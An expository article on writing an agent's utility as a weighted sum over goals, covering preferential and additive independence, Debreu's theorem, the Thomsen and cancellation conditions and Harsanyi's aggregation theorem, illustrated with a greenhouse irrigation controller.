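# Writing an Agent's Utility as a Sum over Its Goals, and What Happens When the Goals Are Not Independent

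## An agent with several quantitative goals and one utility function

People, firms and computer programs often pursue several goals at once, and progress on one usually reduces progress on another. Multiattribute utility theory, the part of decision theory that deals with such cases, combines the goals into a single number so the agent can compare any two courses of action. The simplest way to get this number is to score each goal on its own scale, multiply each score by a weight and add up the results. Decision analysts and designers of planning software have long used this sum. It is correct only for agents with a particular kind of preference, and the goals that designers write down often do not reflect that kind of preference.

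Suppose a program controls a greenhouse's irrigation, heating and lamps, and the owner wants a large tomato harvest, water left in the tank and energy left in the battery at the end of the season. *GreenLight-Gym* (2024), by van Laatum, van Henten and Boersma, presents a simulated tomato greenhouse for training similar programs by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. GreenLight-Gym's reward is the market value of new fruit, minus the cost of CO2, heating and lighting, minus a penalty whenever temperature, CO2 or humidity leaves a permitted range. *Improving greenhouse fruit-production control by integrating reinforcement learning* (2026) uses a reward with the same components.

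### The sum and its parts

An *outcome* is a description of everything the agent cares about after it has acted. In the greenhouse, three numbers are enough to describe one, for instance 300 kilograms of tomatoes, 400 litres of water and 20 kilowatt-hours of energy. Each number is the level of a *parameter*, a measured quantity that a goal is about, which is called an attribute in utility theory. A *partial utility* is a function that gives the worth of each level of one parameter. That term is not standard. Decision analysts use "single-attribute utility function", *Modular Utility Representation for Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Wellman and Doyle, 1992) uses "subutility function", and *Factored Utility*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*, uses "local utility function".

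With n parameters, the sum is

U(x) = w1·u1(x1) + ... + wn·un(xn)

where x is the outcome, xi the level of parameter i, ui its partial utility and wi its *weight*, the constant that scales that partial utility against the others. By the textbook's convention, each partial utility runs from 0 at the worst level to 1 at the best, and the weights add up to 1. A weight then has a definite meaning: it is the gain in U when one parameter goes from its worst level to its best and the rest stay put.

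Let the harvest range from 0 to 400 kilograms, the water from 0 to 1,000 litres and the energy from 0 to 50 kilowatt-hours, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Each partial utility rises linearly from 0 to 1 over its range. The outcome above then scores 0.6·0.75 + 0.3·0.4 + 0.1·0.4 = 0.61. A plan that uses more water and ends with 340 kilograms, 100 litres and 10 kilowatt-hours scores 0.56, so the agent prefers the smaller harvest with more water and energy left.

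The weights depend on these ranges. If the owner installs a 2,000-litre tank and values each litre as before, filling it from empty is worth twice as much, and the rescaled weights become roughly 0.46, 0.46 and 0.08. "Tomatoes matter twice as much as water" is therefore incomplete without the amounts of tomatoes and water being compared.

If an agent knows exactly what each action will lead to, it needs only a *value function*, which ranks outcomes. A *utility function* also ranks risky prospects. To find the *expected utility* of an action, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products. It then picks the action with the highest total, so the distances between utilities matter as well as their order. Suppose one irrigation plan leads for certain to an outcome worth 0.61, while another leads to 0.9 with probability 0.6 and to 0.1 with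 probability 0.4. The risky plan has an expected utility of 0.58, so the agent picks the safe one. If the designer squares every utility, the outcomes keep their order, which is all a value function needs, but the safe plan now scores 0.37 and the risky one 0.49, so the agent's choice changes. As Wellman and Doyle explain, the only changes that preserve every risky choice are multiplying all utilities by a positive constant and adding a constant.

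### Why all-or-nothing goals are too coarse

Much of the early work on automated planning did not use such functions. The designer gave the program a condition to make true, and any plan that made it true counted as a success. In *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, Haddawy and Hanks (1998) reviewed the proceedings of three planning conferences from the 1990s. Of the 67 papers that reported an algorithm and defined its task clearly, 55 defined success this way.

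The definition leaves out much of what an owner cares about. With the goal "harvest at least 300 kilograms", a harvest of 299 is as bad as none. With the goal "harvest 300 kilograms and keep 400 litres", a program that cannot achieve both has no reason to achieve either. Two plans that reach the harvest target count as equally good even if one empties the battery. Haddawy and Hanks state that choosing the plan most likely to reach the goal always agrees with maximising expected utility only if utility is a step function, with one high value for every outcome that meets the goal and one low value for every other outcome.

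Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, give the related example of a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. Outcomes in which the monkey has bananas differ in how many it has, how long it took to get them and whether it slipped on a peel, so some outcomes with bananas are worse than some without. Wellman and Doyle propose interpreting a goal as a condition the agent prefers to its opposite, *all else being equal*. Under this interpretation, reaching a goal can still lower expected utility, because other things rarely stay the same.

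At the other extreme, a designer could let the agent rank complete outcomes in any way at all. This can express any preference, but a planning program must then finish each plan and generate every possible outcome before it can compare plans, and it has no guidance on how to repair a poor one. Haddawy and Hanks look for a middle course. Their model has one utility function for each of the agent's n goals, and one more for what they call residual attributes (time, fuel, wear and tear, money). Each goal's function can give credit for partial or late success. For example, delivering two tons when the goal was three can still have some value, as can delivering at five past twelve when the deadline was noon.

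The model rests on the assumption that the goals and the resources are *mutually utility independent*: the agent's ranking of gambles over any group of them does not depend on where the rest are fixed. This gives less than a sum. For one goal G and the resources R, the result is

U = kG·UG + kR·UR + (1 − kG − kR)·UG·UR

and the product at the end disappears only if the two constants add up to 1. With more goals the formula acquires more products, and the same condition removes them all. Haddawy and Hanks use the plain sum in their worked example, a truck that has to bring four tons of tomatoes to a warehouse within four hours: U = UG + 0.02·UR, where UR depends on the fuel consumed. They do not argue that such assumptions hold in general. Whether they are reasonable, in their view, depends on the decision maker and the problem, and finding out is part of building the model.

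### What the sum saves

An agent with 10 yes-or-no parameters faces 2^10 = 1,024 possible outcomes, and the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* notes that a database of its basic preferences may need a separate number for each. With 20 parameters, there are more than a million outcomes. *Handling Goal Utility Dependencies in a Satisfiability Framework* (Russell and Holden, 2010) gives this exponential growth as the reason for breaking a planner's utility function into smaller pieces. If utility is a sum, the designer supplies one function and one weight per parameter. For yes-or-no parameters, each function is just 0 for no and 1 for yes, so the designer of the 10-parameter agent only has to choose ten weights. A table of every outcome grows even faster when the parameters are graded. With ten levels each for harvest, water and energy, the table has 1,000 entries, while the sum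 needs 30 values and three weights.

The separate pieces are also easier to obtain. The greenhouse owner can say how much better a half-full tank is than an empty one without imagining a particular harvest, and a designer can reuse the answer in another problem.

Planning programs gain something too. In the tomato delivery, a closed truck can take a mountain road or a valley road. The valley road takes ten minutes longer and burns more fuel, and the load arrives intact either way. It is worse for the goal and worse for the resources, so the planner can discard it without calculating any expected utility. By comparisons of this kind Haddawy and Hanks cut 41 possible plans to 13. (The shortcut needs only mutual utility independence, so it works for the version with products as well.)

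All these savings arise because, in a sum, a given improvement in one parameter adds the same amount to U whatever the levels of the others. The designer has to ask whether the agent's preferences are like that.

### Shared effects, value interactions and overlap

Two goals are *orthogonal* when acting for one leaves the partial utility of the other unchanged. (Bostrom (2012) uses the word differently in *The Superintelligent Will*, which defends the thesis that an agent's intelligence and its final goals can vary independently.) People call goals "non-orthogonal" for three reasons, and only two of them are reasons to doubt that the agent's utility can be written as a sum.

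A *shared effect* is the effect of one action on the parameters of several goals. For example, irrigation raises the harvest and drains the tank. Suppose that early in the season, 200 litres of irrigation add 80 kilograms of tomatoes and use 5 kilowatt-hours for pumping. With the weights above, the harvest term gains 0.12, the water term loses 0.06 and the energy term loses 0.01, so irrigating raises the total by 0.05. Late in the season, the same 200 litres add only 30 kilograms, so the harvest term gains 0.045 and the total falls by 0.025. The sum correctly favours irrigating early in the season but not late. A controller that treats the goals one by one, and uses only the harvest term to decide on irrigation, would wrongly irrigate both times.

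Bie, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Calibration-First Reward-Component Auditing for Reinforcement Learning Control in Smart Greenhouses*, point out that heating, ventilation, CO2 dosing, screens and lamps in a greenhouse all affect the same indoor climate. A small rise in the total reward may therefore come from better growth, a shifted temperature setting or just a spell of good weather. They use the total for training but also record seven named components separately, so that a grower can see what contributed to the controller's score.

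In a *value interaction*, the worth of progress on one goal depends on the level reached on another. Suppose the owner also gives the program two maintenance goals, to keep a first water pump working and to keep a second one working. One working pump can irrigate the whole greenhouse. If having no working pump is worth 0, either one alone is worth 0.9 and both are worth 1, then repairing the second pump is worth 0.9 when the first is broken and 0.1 when it works. No single weight for the second pump fits both cases. *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents* calls such things substitutes, because getting one is worth less to an agent that already has the other. With complements, such as a flight and a hotel booking for the same day, getting one is worth more to an agent that already has the other.

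Planning researchers have described both kinds of dependence between goals. Russell and Holden give the examples of a planetary rover for which an image and a rock sample from one site should be worth more together than separately, and a buyer for whom a second set of chairs has negative value because it clutters the room. Do, Benton and colleagues observe in *Planning with Goal Utility Dependencies* that earlier work on planners that may leave some goals unmet assumed independent goals, and so additive utilities, although this assumption fails in many real problems.

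An action's effect on two goals is easily mistaken for an interaction between the goals' values. Haddawy and Hanks distinguish the two with examples about trucks. In the first, a truck must reach a depot by noon and also be clean, but the only road is muddy. There may be no plan that achieves both, yet a clean truck is worth just as much at the depot as anywhere else, so utility can still be written as a sum over the two goals. In the second, a truck must be fuelled and loaded by seven in the morning. Either one is worth almost nothing without the other, however easy both are to provide. Haddawy and Hanks therefore treat "fuelled and loaded" as a single goal with two components, which makes the top-level goals independent again but requires a more complicated function inside that goal.

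*Overlap* occurs when two parameters measure partly the same thing, or when one matters only as a means to the other. Suppose tomatoes sell at a fixed price and the designer adds revenue from the harvest to the list, with the same weight of 0.6 as kilograms harvested. After rescaling, the two together carry a weight of 0.75, while water drops to about 0.19 and energy to about 0.06. The score for the late irrigation, 200 litres for 30 kilograms, rises from −0.025 to +0.0125, so the program drains the tank even though the owner's wishes have not changed. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a domestic example, a choice between a small central flat and a larger one in the suburbs. Scored for location, size and cost, the suburban flat wins by 0 to −2. When the list also includes a short commute and getting up later, both of which come with the location, the central flat wins by the same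 margin.

Goals can also start to overlap when the model changes. *Improving greenhouse fruit-production control by integrating reinforcement learning* penalizes its controller for an unfavourable indoor climate, because such a climate can cause crop disease and the crop model leaves out the resulting loss of fruit. The penalty and the revenue term therefore measure different things. If someone adds disease to the model and leaves the penalty unchanged, the reward will count the same lost tomatoes twice, once as lower revenue and once through the penalty.

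## When certain outcomes can be ranked by a sum

Before writing a sum, a designer can check whether the agent's preferences allow one. The check is simplest when every action leads to a known outcome, because the agent then needs only a value function. A sum ranks the outcomes correctly if the agent finds x at least as good as y exactly when

v1(x1) + ... + vn(xn) ≥ v1(y1) + ... + vn(yn)

where each vi is a partial utility already multiplied by its weight. Economists and psychologists worked out when such functions exist in the early 1960s, and their theory goes by the name of *conjoint measurement*.

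The terms in the sum can be nonlinear. Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM* (multiple criteria decision making), describe a person who prefers three pairs of trousers to three jackets, but also prefers three of each to six pairs of trousers. A sum can represent both preferences if each additional pair of trousers adds less than the one before, but not if each garment has a fixed value.

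### Preferential independence

A group of parameters is *preferentially independent* of the rest if the agent ranks the group's levels the same way no matter what levels the rest are fixed at. Bouyssou and Pirlot point out that most gourmets violate this condition when they choose a meal, because they prefer red wine with beef and white wine with fish. No sum can rank meals this way, since a sum ranks the two wines in the same order with every main course. A wish for variety can also violate the condition. Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, imagines a diner who prefers steak tonight if there will be chicken tomorrow, and chicken tonight if there will be steak tomorrow. Some decision analysts blame such cases on a poor choice of parameters and look for better ones.

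Checking each parameter by itself is not enough. Bergstrom's *Lecture Notes on Separable Preferences* gives the example of a commuter who prefers a car to a bicycle when she has ten gallons of petrol, and a bicycle to a car when she has none. She may always want more of each good, so each one passes on its own, but her ranking of cars against bicycles depends on how much petrol she has.

The two water pumps in the greenhouse are a similar case. If the owner cares only about the pumps, a sum that gives each working pump one point ranks the outcomes correctly despite the value interaction, with two working pumps above one and one above none. The interaction affects the ranking once the owner has to trade working pumps against the tomato harvest. The owner might give up 50 kilograms of tomatoes to repair the second pump when the first is broken, but not when the first works. The ranking of combinations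 of second pump and harvest then depends on whether the first pump works, and no sum over the three parameters can reproduce it.

### Debreu's theorem

The economist Gerard Debreu proved the central result in 1960, in a paper reprinted as *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (Debreu, 1983). A ranking has a value function that is a sum of continuous terms if it meets these conditions:

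- It is complete and transitive. The agent can compare any two outcomes, and if x is at least as good as y and y at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.
- It is continuous. If the agent strictly prefers x to y, the preference survives small enough changes to either.
- The levels of each parameter form a connected space, which means roughly that they have no gaps, and the ranking covers every combination of levels. All the tank levels from 0 to 1,000 litres form a connected space. Ten separate levels do not.
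- At least three parameters matter, in the sense that changing one of them alone sometimes makes an outcome better or worse.
- Every group of parameters is preferentially independent of the rest.

Debreu also needed a technical assumption called separability. *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations* (Wakker, 1988) showed that the theorem holds without it. It is easy to prove the converse, that any sum of continuous terms produces a ranking that is complete, transitive, continuous and independent.

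With harvest, water and energy, the last condition covers six groups, but only two need checking if the other conditions hold. If the ranking of combinations of harvest and water does not depend on energy, and the ranking of combinations of water and energy does not depend on the harvest, independence also holds for the other four groups.

### Building the terms from equal steps

The proof also shows how to find the terms. Bouyssou and Pirlot compare the method to measuring a rod by laying copies of a shorter rod end to end, except that a step on one parameter is used to measure another.

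The analyst starts from 200 kilograms of tomatoes and 100 litres of water in the tank, and assigns one unit of value to the step from 200 to 220 kilograms. The analyst then asks the owner how much water would make up for missing that step. If the owner finds 200 kilograms with 150 litres exactly as good as 220 kilograms with 100 litres, the step from 100 to 150 litres is also worth one unit. Next, the analyst asks what tank level, with 200 kilograms, would match 220 kilograms with 150 litres. If the owner answers 210 litres, and then 290 when the question is repeated with 210 in place of 150, the tank levels 100, 150, 210 and 290 have the values 0, 1, 2 and 3. The steps grow from 50 to 60 to 80 litres, so a litre is worth less on average in each successive step.

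The analyst can then reverse the procedure and use the water steps to measure the harvest. If 245 kilograms with 100 litres is as good as 220 kilograms with 150 litres, the second harvest step runs from 220 to 245 kilograms. Starting with smaller steps gives the values between these points.

The procedure assumes that a matching level exists whenever the analyst asks for one, and that a finite number of steps is enough to pass any level. Mathematicians call the second assumption the *Archimedean* condition.

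We still need to check that the values add up. The pair (2, 1) denotes the outcome two steps up in harvest and one step up in water. By construction, (0, 3) is as good as (1, 2), and (3, 0) is as good as (2, 1). All four outcomes total 3, so ranking them by a sum also requires (1, 2) to be as good as (2, 1). The owner's answers so far do not ensure this.

With a third parameter, independence is enough to show that two harvest steps and one water step are as good as one harvest step and two water steps. Suppose the analyst has found a step in battery charge worth one unit, and each outcome is now written as (harvest, water, energy). With water at its starting level, two harvest steps are as good as one harvest step and one energy step. By independence, the same holds with water one step up, so (2, 1, 0) is as good as (1, 1, 1). The same argument for water and energy, with harvest held one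 step up, shows that (1, 2, 0) is as good as (1, 1, 1). Hence (2, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 0) are equally good.

Bouyssou and Pirlot report that analysts seldom use this procedure. People are less sure when two outcomes are equally good than when one is better, they have to judge hypothetical outcomes, and an error in the first step carries over into later ones. Many analysts therefore draw up each partial function separately and fit the weights afterwards. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022) discusses a study in which project teams agreed on the shape of each function (linear, concave, convex or S-shaped) before weighting and adding them. When Smith asks whether preferential independence is enough to justify the sum, Dyer agrees that it is, but with a reservation about partial functions that people define separately. Preferential independence guarantees that some set of terms has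 a sum that ranks the outcomes correctly, but terms drawn up separately may not be that set.

### One scale and free constants

Once the analyst has chosen a starting point and a unit, the owner's preferences fix every term. If v1, ..., vn and w1, ..., wn are two sets of terms that give the same ranking, then

vi(xi) = a·wi(xi) + bi

with the same positive number a for every parameter and a separate constant bi for each one. Bergstrom gives a short proof for smooth, increasing terms. Since both totals rank outcomes the same way, one total is an increasing function F of the other. Differentiating with respect to one parameter and then another gives zero for the v-total, which has no mixed terms, and F″·wi′·wj′ for the other side. The slopes wi′ and wj′ are positive, so F″ must be zero and F is a straight line.

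A designer can add any constant to a term because only the sizes of the steps between its values matter. The terms must keep a common scale, however. If the designer doubles the harvest term alone, every exchange rate between tomatoes and the other parameters changes, and so does the ranking. Bouyssou and Pirlot therefore call it a critical mistake to set weights by asking which parameter is more important. In their procedure, the analyst learns only which steps are worth the same.

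This uniqueness applies only to sums. A designer can replace the total V with any increasing function of V without changing the ranking, such as e^V, which is a product of one factor per parameter. The ranking of certain outcomes therefore doesn't justify taking expected values of V rather than of e^V. Using the sum to choose between gambles requires a stronger condition, additive independence.

### Why two parameters need more

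With only harvest and water, the groups to check are the two single parameters. Anyone who always prefers more tomatoes and more water passes, however oddly they trade one for the other. The missing link between (1, 2) and (2, 1) now has to come from an extra assumption, the *Thomsen condition*. Let x, y and z be levels of one parameter and p, q and r levels of the other, and write ~ for "exactly as good as". The condition is

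(x, r) ~ (z, q) and (z, p) ~ (y, r) imply (x, p) ~ (y, q).

The Thomsen condition requires that if (x, r) ~ (z, q) and (z, p) ~ (y, r), then (x, p) ~ (y, q), where ~ means indifference. Every sum satisfies this condition. If the first two indifferences are written as equations and added, v1(z) and v2(r) appear on both sides and cancel, leaving v1(x) + v2(p) = v1(y) + v2(q). For example, if z and r are the starting levels, y and p are one step up, and x and q are two steps up, the condition gives (2, 1) ~ (1, 2). Wakker proves that when there are two parameters, both of which matter and range over connected spaces, a ranking can be represented by a continuous sum exactly when it is complete, transitive, continuous and independent and meets the Thomsen condition.

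The condition comes from geometry. Outcomes can be plotted on a graph with harvest on one axis and water on the other. Vertical lines join outcomes with equal harvests, horizontal lines join those with equal amounts of water, and curves join those that are equally good. A sum can rank the outcomes if stretching and squeezing the axes can turn the curves into parallel straight lines. Debreu's proof builds on a theorem about three such families of curves, which G. Thomsen proved for smooth curves and W. Blaschke proved in general.

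For a smooth value function V(x, y) with positive slopes Vx and Vy, calculus gives a quicker test, which Bergstrom sets as an exercise. If V is an increasing function of v1(x) + v2(y), then Vx/Vy = v1′(x)/v2′(y). The logarithm of this ratio is a function of x minus a function of y, so

∂²/∂x∂y ln(Vx/Vy) = 0.

Conversely, if the mixed derivative is zero for all levels in a rectangle, the ratio has the form a(x)/b(y). Integrating a and b gives the two terms, and their sum has the same indifference curves as V.

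If V = xy, with x and y positive, then Vx/Vy = y/x. The logarithm of this ratio is ln y − ln x, whose mixed derivative is zero, so outcomes can be ranked by the sum ln x + ln y.

The ranking given by V = x + y + xy² cannot be represented by a sum of a function of x and a function of y. The ratio of V's partial derivatives, V_x/V_y, is (1 + y²)/(1 + 2xy). A sum would require the mixed derivative of this ratio's logarithm to be zero everywhere, but it is −2/(1 + 2xy)², which is never zero. The ranking also violates the Thomsen condition at whole-number values. V equals 7 at both (3, 1) and (1, 2), and 13 at both (1, 3) and (6, 1). The condition then requires (3, 3) and (6, 2) to rank equally, but V is 33 at (3, 3) and 32 at (6, 2).

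A product in the formula is therefore no proof that a sum is impossible. Bergstrom's example is 1 + x + y + xy, which equals (1 + x)(1 + y) and becomes a sum when one takes logarithms. The same trick works on Haddawy and Hanks's formula for a goal and resources. With constants of 0.5 and 0.3, it reads U = 0.5·UG + 0.3·UR + 0.2·UG·UR, and

0.2·U + 0.15 = (0.2·UG + 0.3)(0.2·UR + 0.5).

The logarithm of the right-hand side is a sum that ranks outcomes that are certain in the same order as U. The product matters only when the agent chooses between gambles.

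### Continuity or solvability

Debreu's proof is known as the topological approach because it relies on continuity and connected spaces. Duncan Luce and John Tukey introduced an algebraic approach in 1964. Instead of continuity, they assumed an Archimedean condition and *solvability*, which means that the matching levels needed for the step procedure exist.

Their strong version of solvability requires that, for any outcome and any levels of the other parameters, some level of the remaining parameter produces an equally good outcome. Bouyssou and Pirlot show how this can fail with the example of a firm that cares about profit and its public image. There may be no profit large enough to make investing in cocaine as good as investing in software. Luce weakened the assumption in 1966, and Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky used the weaker version in their 1971 book *Foundations of Measurement*.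 This version, called *restricted* solvability, requires such a level to exist only when one level of the parameter produces a better outcome than the one to be matched and another level produces a worse one.

The algebraic route covers more cases. Krantz and colleagues proved that continuity on connected spaces implies restricted solvability and the Archimedean condition. The converse fails for three parameters that each take the values 1, 2 and 3, with outcomes ranked by their total. Debreu's theorem does not apply here because the levels have gaps, but the algebraic theorem does because the steps are equal. Wakker proved that when at least two parameters matter and the ranking is continuous on connected spaces, any sum that represents it is continuous too. Debreu's theorem therefore follows from the algebraic one. Wakker prefers the algebraic route for this reason, and also finds solvability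 closer to how people think about preferences.

Both routes include an assumption that is hard to test. Wakker imagines a scientist who records a person's ranking of 27 outcomes, with each of three parameters at −1, 0 or 1. The scientist finds no violation of completeness, transitivity or independence, and no finite set of observations can refute continuity on its own. But the person is indifferent between (−1, 0, 0) and (0, −1, 0), and between (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0). Any sum that fits these two indifferences must rate (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) equally, yet the person strictly prefers (1, 0, 0). A designer who checks independence at a few levels and assumes continuity could therefore wrongly conclude that a sum exists.

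### Discrete levels and impossible combinations

If the levels are coarse grades, exact matches are rare and the step procedure usually breaks down. Independence is then too weak, and even adding the Thomsen condition may not help. Bouyssou and Pirlot give a ranking of nine outcomes that shows this. With harvests and tank levels in place of their letters, and 1 for the best outcome, it is:

| | Full tank | Half-full tank | Nearly empty tank |
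|---|---|---|---|
| Large harvest | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Medium harvest | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Small harvest | 6 | 7 | 9 |

A larger harvest or a fuller tank is always better, so independence holds, and the Thomsen condition holds trivially because no two outcomes are equally good. But no sum can reproduce this ranking. A small harvest with a half-full tank ranks above a medium harvest with a nearly empty one, so in a sum the lower half of the tank must add more than the step from a small harvest to a medium one. A medium harvest with a full tank ranks above a large harvest with a half-full tank, so the upper half must add more than the step from medium to large. Together, these imply that a small harvest with a full tank ranks above a large harvest with a nearly empty tank, but the small harvest with a full tank ranks sixth and the large harvest with a nearly empty tank ranks fourth.

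In the three comparisons behind this contradiction, each harvest level and each tank level occurs as often among the preferred outcomes as among the rejected ones, so in a sum the two sides would have equal totals. A *cancellation condition* rules out patterns like this up to a given length. For a finite set of outcomes, a complete ranking has a sum exactly when it meets the cancellation conditions of every length, and no fixed length is enough for sets of all sizes. For a set of known size, Slinko (2007), in *Additive Representability of Finite Measurement Structures*, reports a limit that Fishburn proved in 1997. The number of distinct comparisons to consider is at most the total number of levels, minus the number of parameters, plus one. For harvest, water and energy with ten levels each, the limit is 30 − 3 + 1 = 28.

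A designer can leave the search to a computer. The value of each level is treated as an unknown, each preference as an inequality and each indifference as an equation. Linear programming then either finds values that satisfy them all or shows that none exist. If none exist, Bouyssou and Pirlot suggest looking for values that violate as few of the judgments as possible, or asking the person to reconsider some of them. Fishburn advises designers to deliberately try to construct a violation, and warns that a sum may not exist even where it would be convenient.

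When a sum exists on a finite set, the preferences may not determine its terms. Bouyssou and Pirlot give a ranking of six outcomes in which one parameter has three levels. The levels can be worth 0, 1 and 3 or 0, 2 and 3, and no change of scale or constants turns one set of values into the other. A designer who also needs the sizes of the terms has to get them from something other than the ranking.

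Many problems mix the two kinds of parameter. Harvest and water vary smoothly, while a pump either works or does not. Gonzales proves in *Additive Utility Without Restricted Solvability on Every Components* that restricted solvability on two parameters can be enough, but the ranking must then meet further conditions on how the discrete parameters trade off against the smooth ones. Solvability on only one parameter is not enough. If some change in harvest and water can make up for a broken pump, the pump's term is as well determined as the others. If no change within their ranges can, the preferences give only a lower limit on the pump's value.

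Both theorems also assume that the agent ranks every combination of levels, including a full harvest with a full tank, which may be impossible in any greenhouse. The owner may still be able to say how good that would be. But if the ranking covers only the combinations that can occur, the theorems no longer apply as they stand, and Bouyssou and Pirlot note that results for such sets are hard to obtain. If there are finitely many outcomes, the cancellation conditions and the linear program still work as before, and the designer has fewer inequalities to solve.

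## When a sum also holds for risky choices

A greenhouse owner who cares only about harvest and water might rank outcomes that involve no risk by the product U = x1·x2, with x1 in hundreds of kilograms and x2 in hundreds of litres. The sum V = ln x1 + ln x2 puts these outcomes in the same order. Suppose a cautious irrigation plan is certain to give 250 kilograms and 250 litres, while a risky plan is equally likely to give 100 of each or 400 of each. An owner who maximises expected U chooses the risky plan, because its expected U is (1 + 16)/2 = 8.5, compared with 6.25 for the cautious plan. If the owner maximises expected V instead, the cautious plan is better, with an expected V of 1.83 compared with 1.39.

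These agents differ only in their attitude to risk, so the designer cannot tell them apart by asking about outcomes that are certain. Sums that rank those outcomes the same way differ only in scale and added constants, so the agent's utility function is itself a sum only if it equals a·V + b, where a > 0. To find out whether it does, the designer has to ask about gambles.

### Additive independence

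A gamble over harvest and water assigns a probability to each combination of levels. The *marginal* probability of a given harvest is the sum of the probabilities of all combinations with that harvest, and likewise for water. Parameters are *additively independent* if the agent is indifferent between any two gambles that have the same marginal probabilities for every parameter.

Fishburn (1965), in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets*, observed that most procedures for rating people and products depend on such a condition, often implicitly, and that nobody had defined it satisfactorily for gambles. He defined it using indifference between certain pairs of gambles. With two parameters, each pair uses two levels of the harvest, x1 and y1, and two levels of the water, x2 and y2. A *matched* gamble leads to (x1, x2) or (y1, y2), each with probability 1/2. A *crossed* gamble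 leads to (x1, y2) or (y1, x2), each with probability 1/2. If x1 and x2 are the high levels, the matched gamble brings plenty of both or a shortage of both, and the crossed gamble always brings plenty of one and a shortage of the other. Each level has probability 1/2 in both gambles, so additive independence requires the agent to be indifferent between them.

The additive form follows in a few lines. Indifference means that the two expected utilities are equal, and multiplying both by two gives

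U(x1, x2) + U(y1, y2) = U(x1, y2) + U(y1, x2).

Now keep y1 and y2 fixed, say at no harvest and an empty tank, and choose the scale so that U(y1, y2) = 0. Define u1(x1) as U(x1, y2), the utility of a harvest with an empty tank, and u2(x2) as U(y1, x2), the utility of a tank level with no harvest. The equation becomes

U(x1, x2) = u1(x1) + u2(x2)

for every harvest x1 and every tank level x2. Conversely, if U is a sum, both gambles have an expected utility of half of u1(x1) + u1(y1) + u2(x2) + u2(y2), so the agent is indifferent.

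With more parameters, we can use the same argument to split them off one at a time. If we first separate harvest from water and energy, we get U(x1, x2, x3) = U(x1, y2, y3) + U(y1, x2, x3). We can then hold harvest at y1 and use the argument again to split U(y1, x2, x3) into a term for water and a term for energy.

Debreu's theorem for choices without risk needs continuity, levels without gaps and at least three parameters that matter. Fishburn's result needs none of these, so it also covers a pump that either works or does not. It can do without them because an agent that maximises expected utility already has a utility scale on which the sizes of differences matter. Without risk, the analyst has to construct such a scale from equal steps.

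The proof assumes that every combination of levels is possible. Suppose a greenhouse has three harvest levels and three tank levels, but only six of the nine combinations can occur: small–low, small–half, medium–half, medium–full, large–full and large–low. A matched and a crossed gamble together need four outcomes at the corners of a rectangle, and these six contain no rectangle, so any utility function passes the test. But a gamble with equal chances of small–low, medium–half and large–full has the same marginal probabilities as one with equal chances of small–half, medium–full and large–low. If utility is a sum, the two gambles have the same expected utility, but the owner may prefer one of them. A designer who wants a sum therefore has to check the full definition, which covers all gambles with the same marginals, and this check is sufficient when the set of possible outcomes is finite.

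### Why correlation stops mattering

The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, whether or not the quantities are correlated. Under an additive utility function, the expected utility of an action is therefore

w1·E[u1(x1)] + ... + wn·E[un(xn)]

where E stands for the expected value. Each term depends only on the marginal probabilities of one parameter. With ten levels each for harvest, water and energy, a planner needs 27 probabilities to work this out, since the ten for each parameter must add up to 1. It would need 999 to describe how the three vary together.

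The additive form also restricts what preferences the agent can have. Suppose a dry summer can spoil the harvest and empty the tank at once. An additive agent is indifferent between this arrangement and one in which bad harvests always come with full tanks, provided the probability of each loss is the same in both. An owner who could survive either loss but not both would prefer the second arrangement.

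The two irrigation pumps show the same thing. Having no working pump is worth 0, having one is worth 0.9, and having two is worth 1. The owner can wire both pumps to one unreliable circuit, so that both work half the time and neither works the other half. Alternatively, the owner can install a switch that always powers exactly one pump, chosen at random. The expected utility is 0.5 with the shared circuit and 0.9 with the switch. A sum that gives one point per working pump ranks the certain outcomes correctly, but it rates the two arrangements equally because each pump works half the time under both.

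The agent prefers the crossed gamble with substitutes, such as the pumps, and the matched gamble with complements. *Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 1995) gives an example of complements with two yes-or-no parameters, health and wealth. Both gambles in the table give the agent an even chance of being healthy and an even chance of being wealthy.

| Outcome | Utility | Probability if health and wealth are unrelated | Probability if they always go together |
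|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy and wealthy | 5 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Healthy only | 2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Wealthy only | 1 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Expected utility | | 2 | 2.5 |

A sum would have to give both gambles the same expected utility, so no sum fits the agent's preferences between them. Health adds 2 to the agent's utility if it lacks wealth and 4 if it has wealth, whereas in a sum health would add the same amount either way. When outcomes are certain, a sum with two points for health and one for wealth is enough, because its totals of 3 for both, 2 for health alone, 1 for wealth alone and 0 for neither fall in the right order.

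Bacchus and Grove also use the example to distinguish additive independence from utility independence. The agent prefers the gamble with the better chance of health whether or not it is wealthy, and the gamble with the better chance of wealth whether or not it is healthy, so each parameter is utility independent of the other. A designer who varies one parameter at a time, even with gambles, would miss the interaction, because it appears only in gambles that vary both.

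### Harsanyi's theorem with goals in place of people

The economist John Harsanyi derived the weighted sum differently in 1955, while studying how to rank prospects for a whole society. Mongin (1994) states the theorem as follows. If the individuals and a social planner all rank prospects by the expected value of a utility function, and the planner is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is, then the planner's utility function is a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions, plus a constant. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, applies the theorem to agents that combine several objectives, including the competing interests of one person.

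For one agent, each goal comes with a ranking of gambles, namely the ranking the agent would have if nothing else mattered. The premises are then:

- For each goal i, the expected value of some function Ui represents the goal's ranking.
- The expected value of some function U represents the agent's overall ranking.
- If two gambles tie in the ranking of every goal, they tie in the overall ranking. Economists call this *Pareto indifference*.

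It follows that U = c + w1·U1 + ... + wn·Un.

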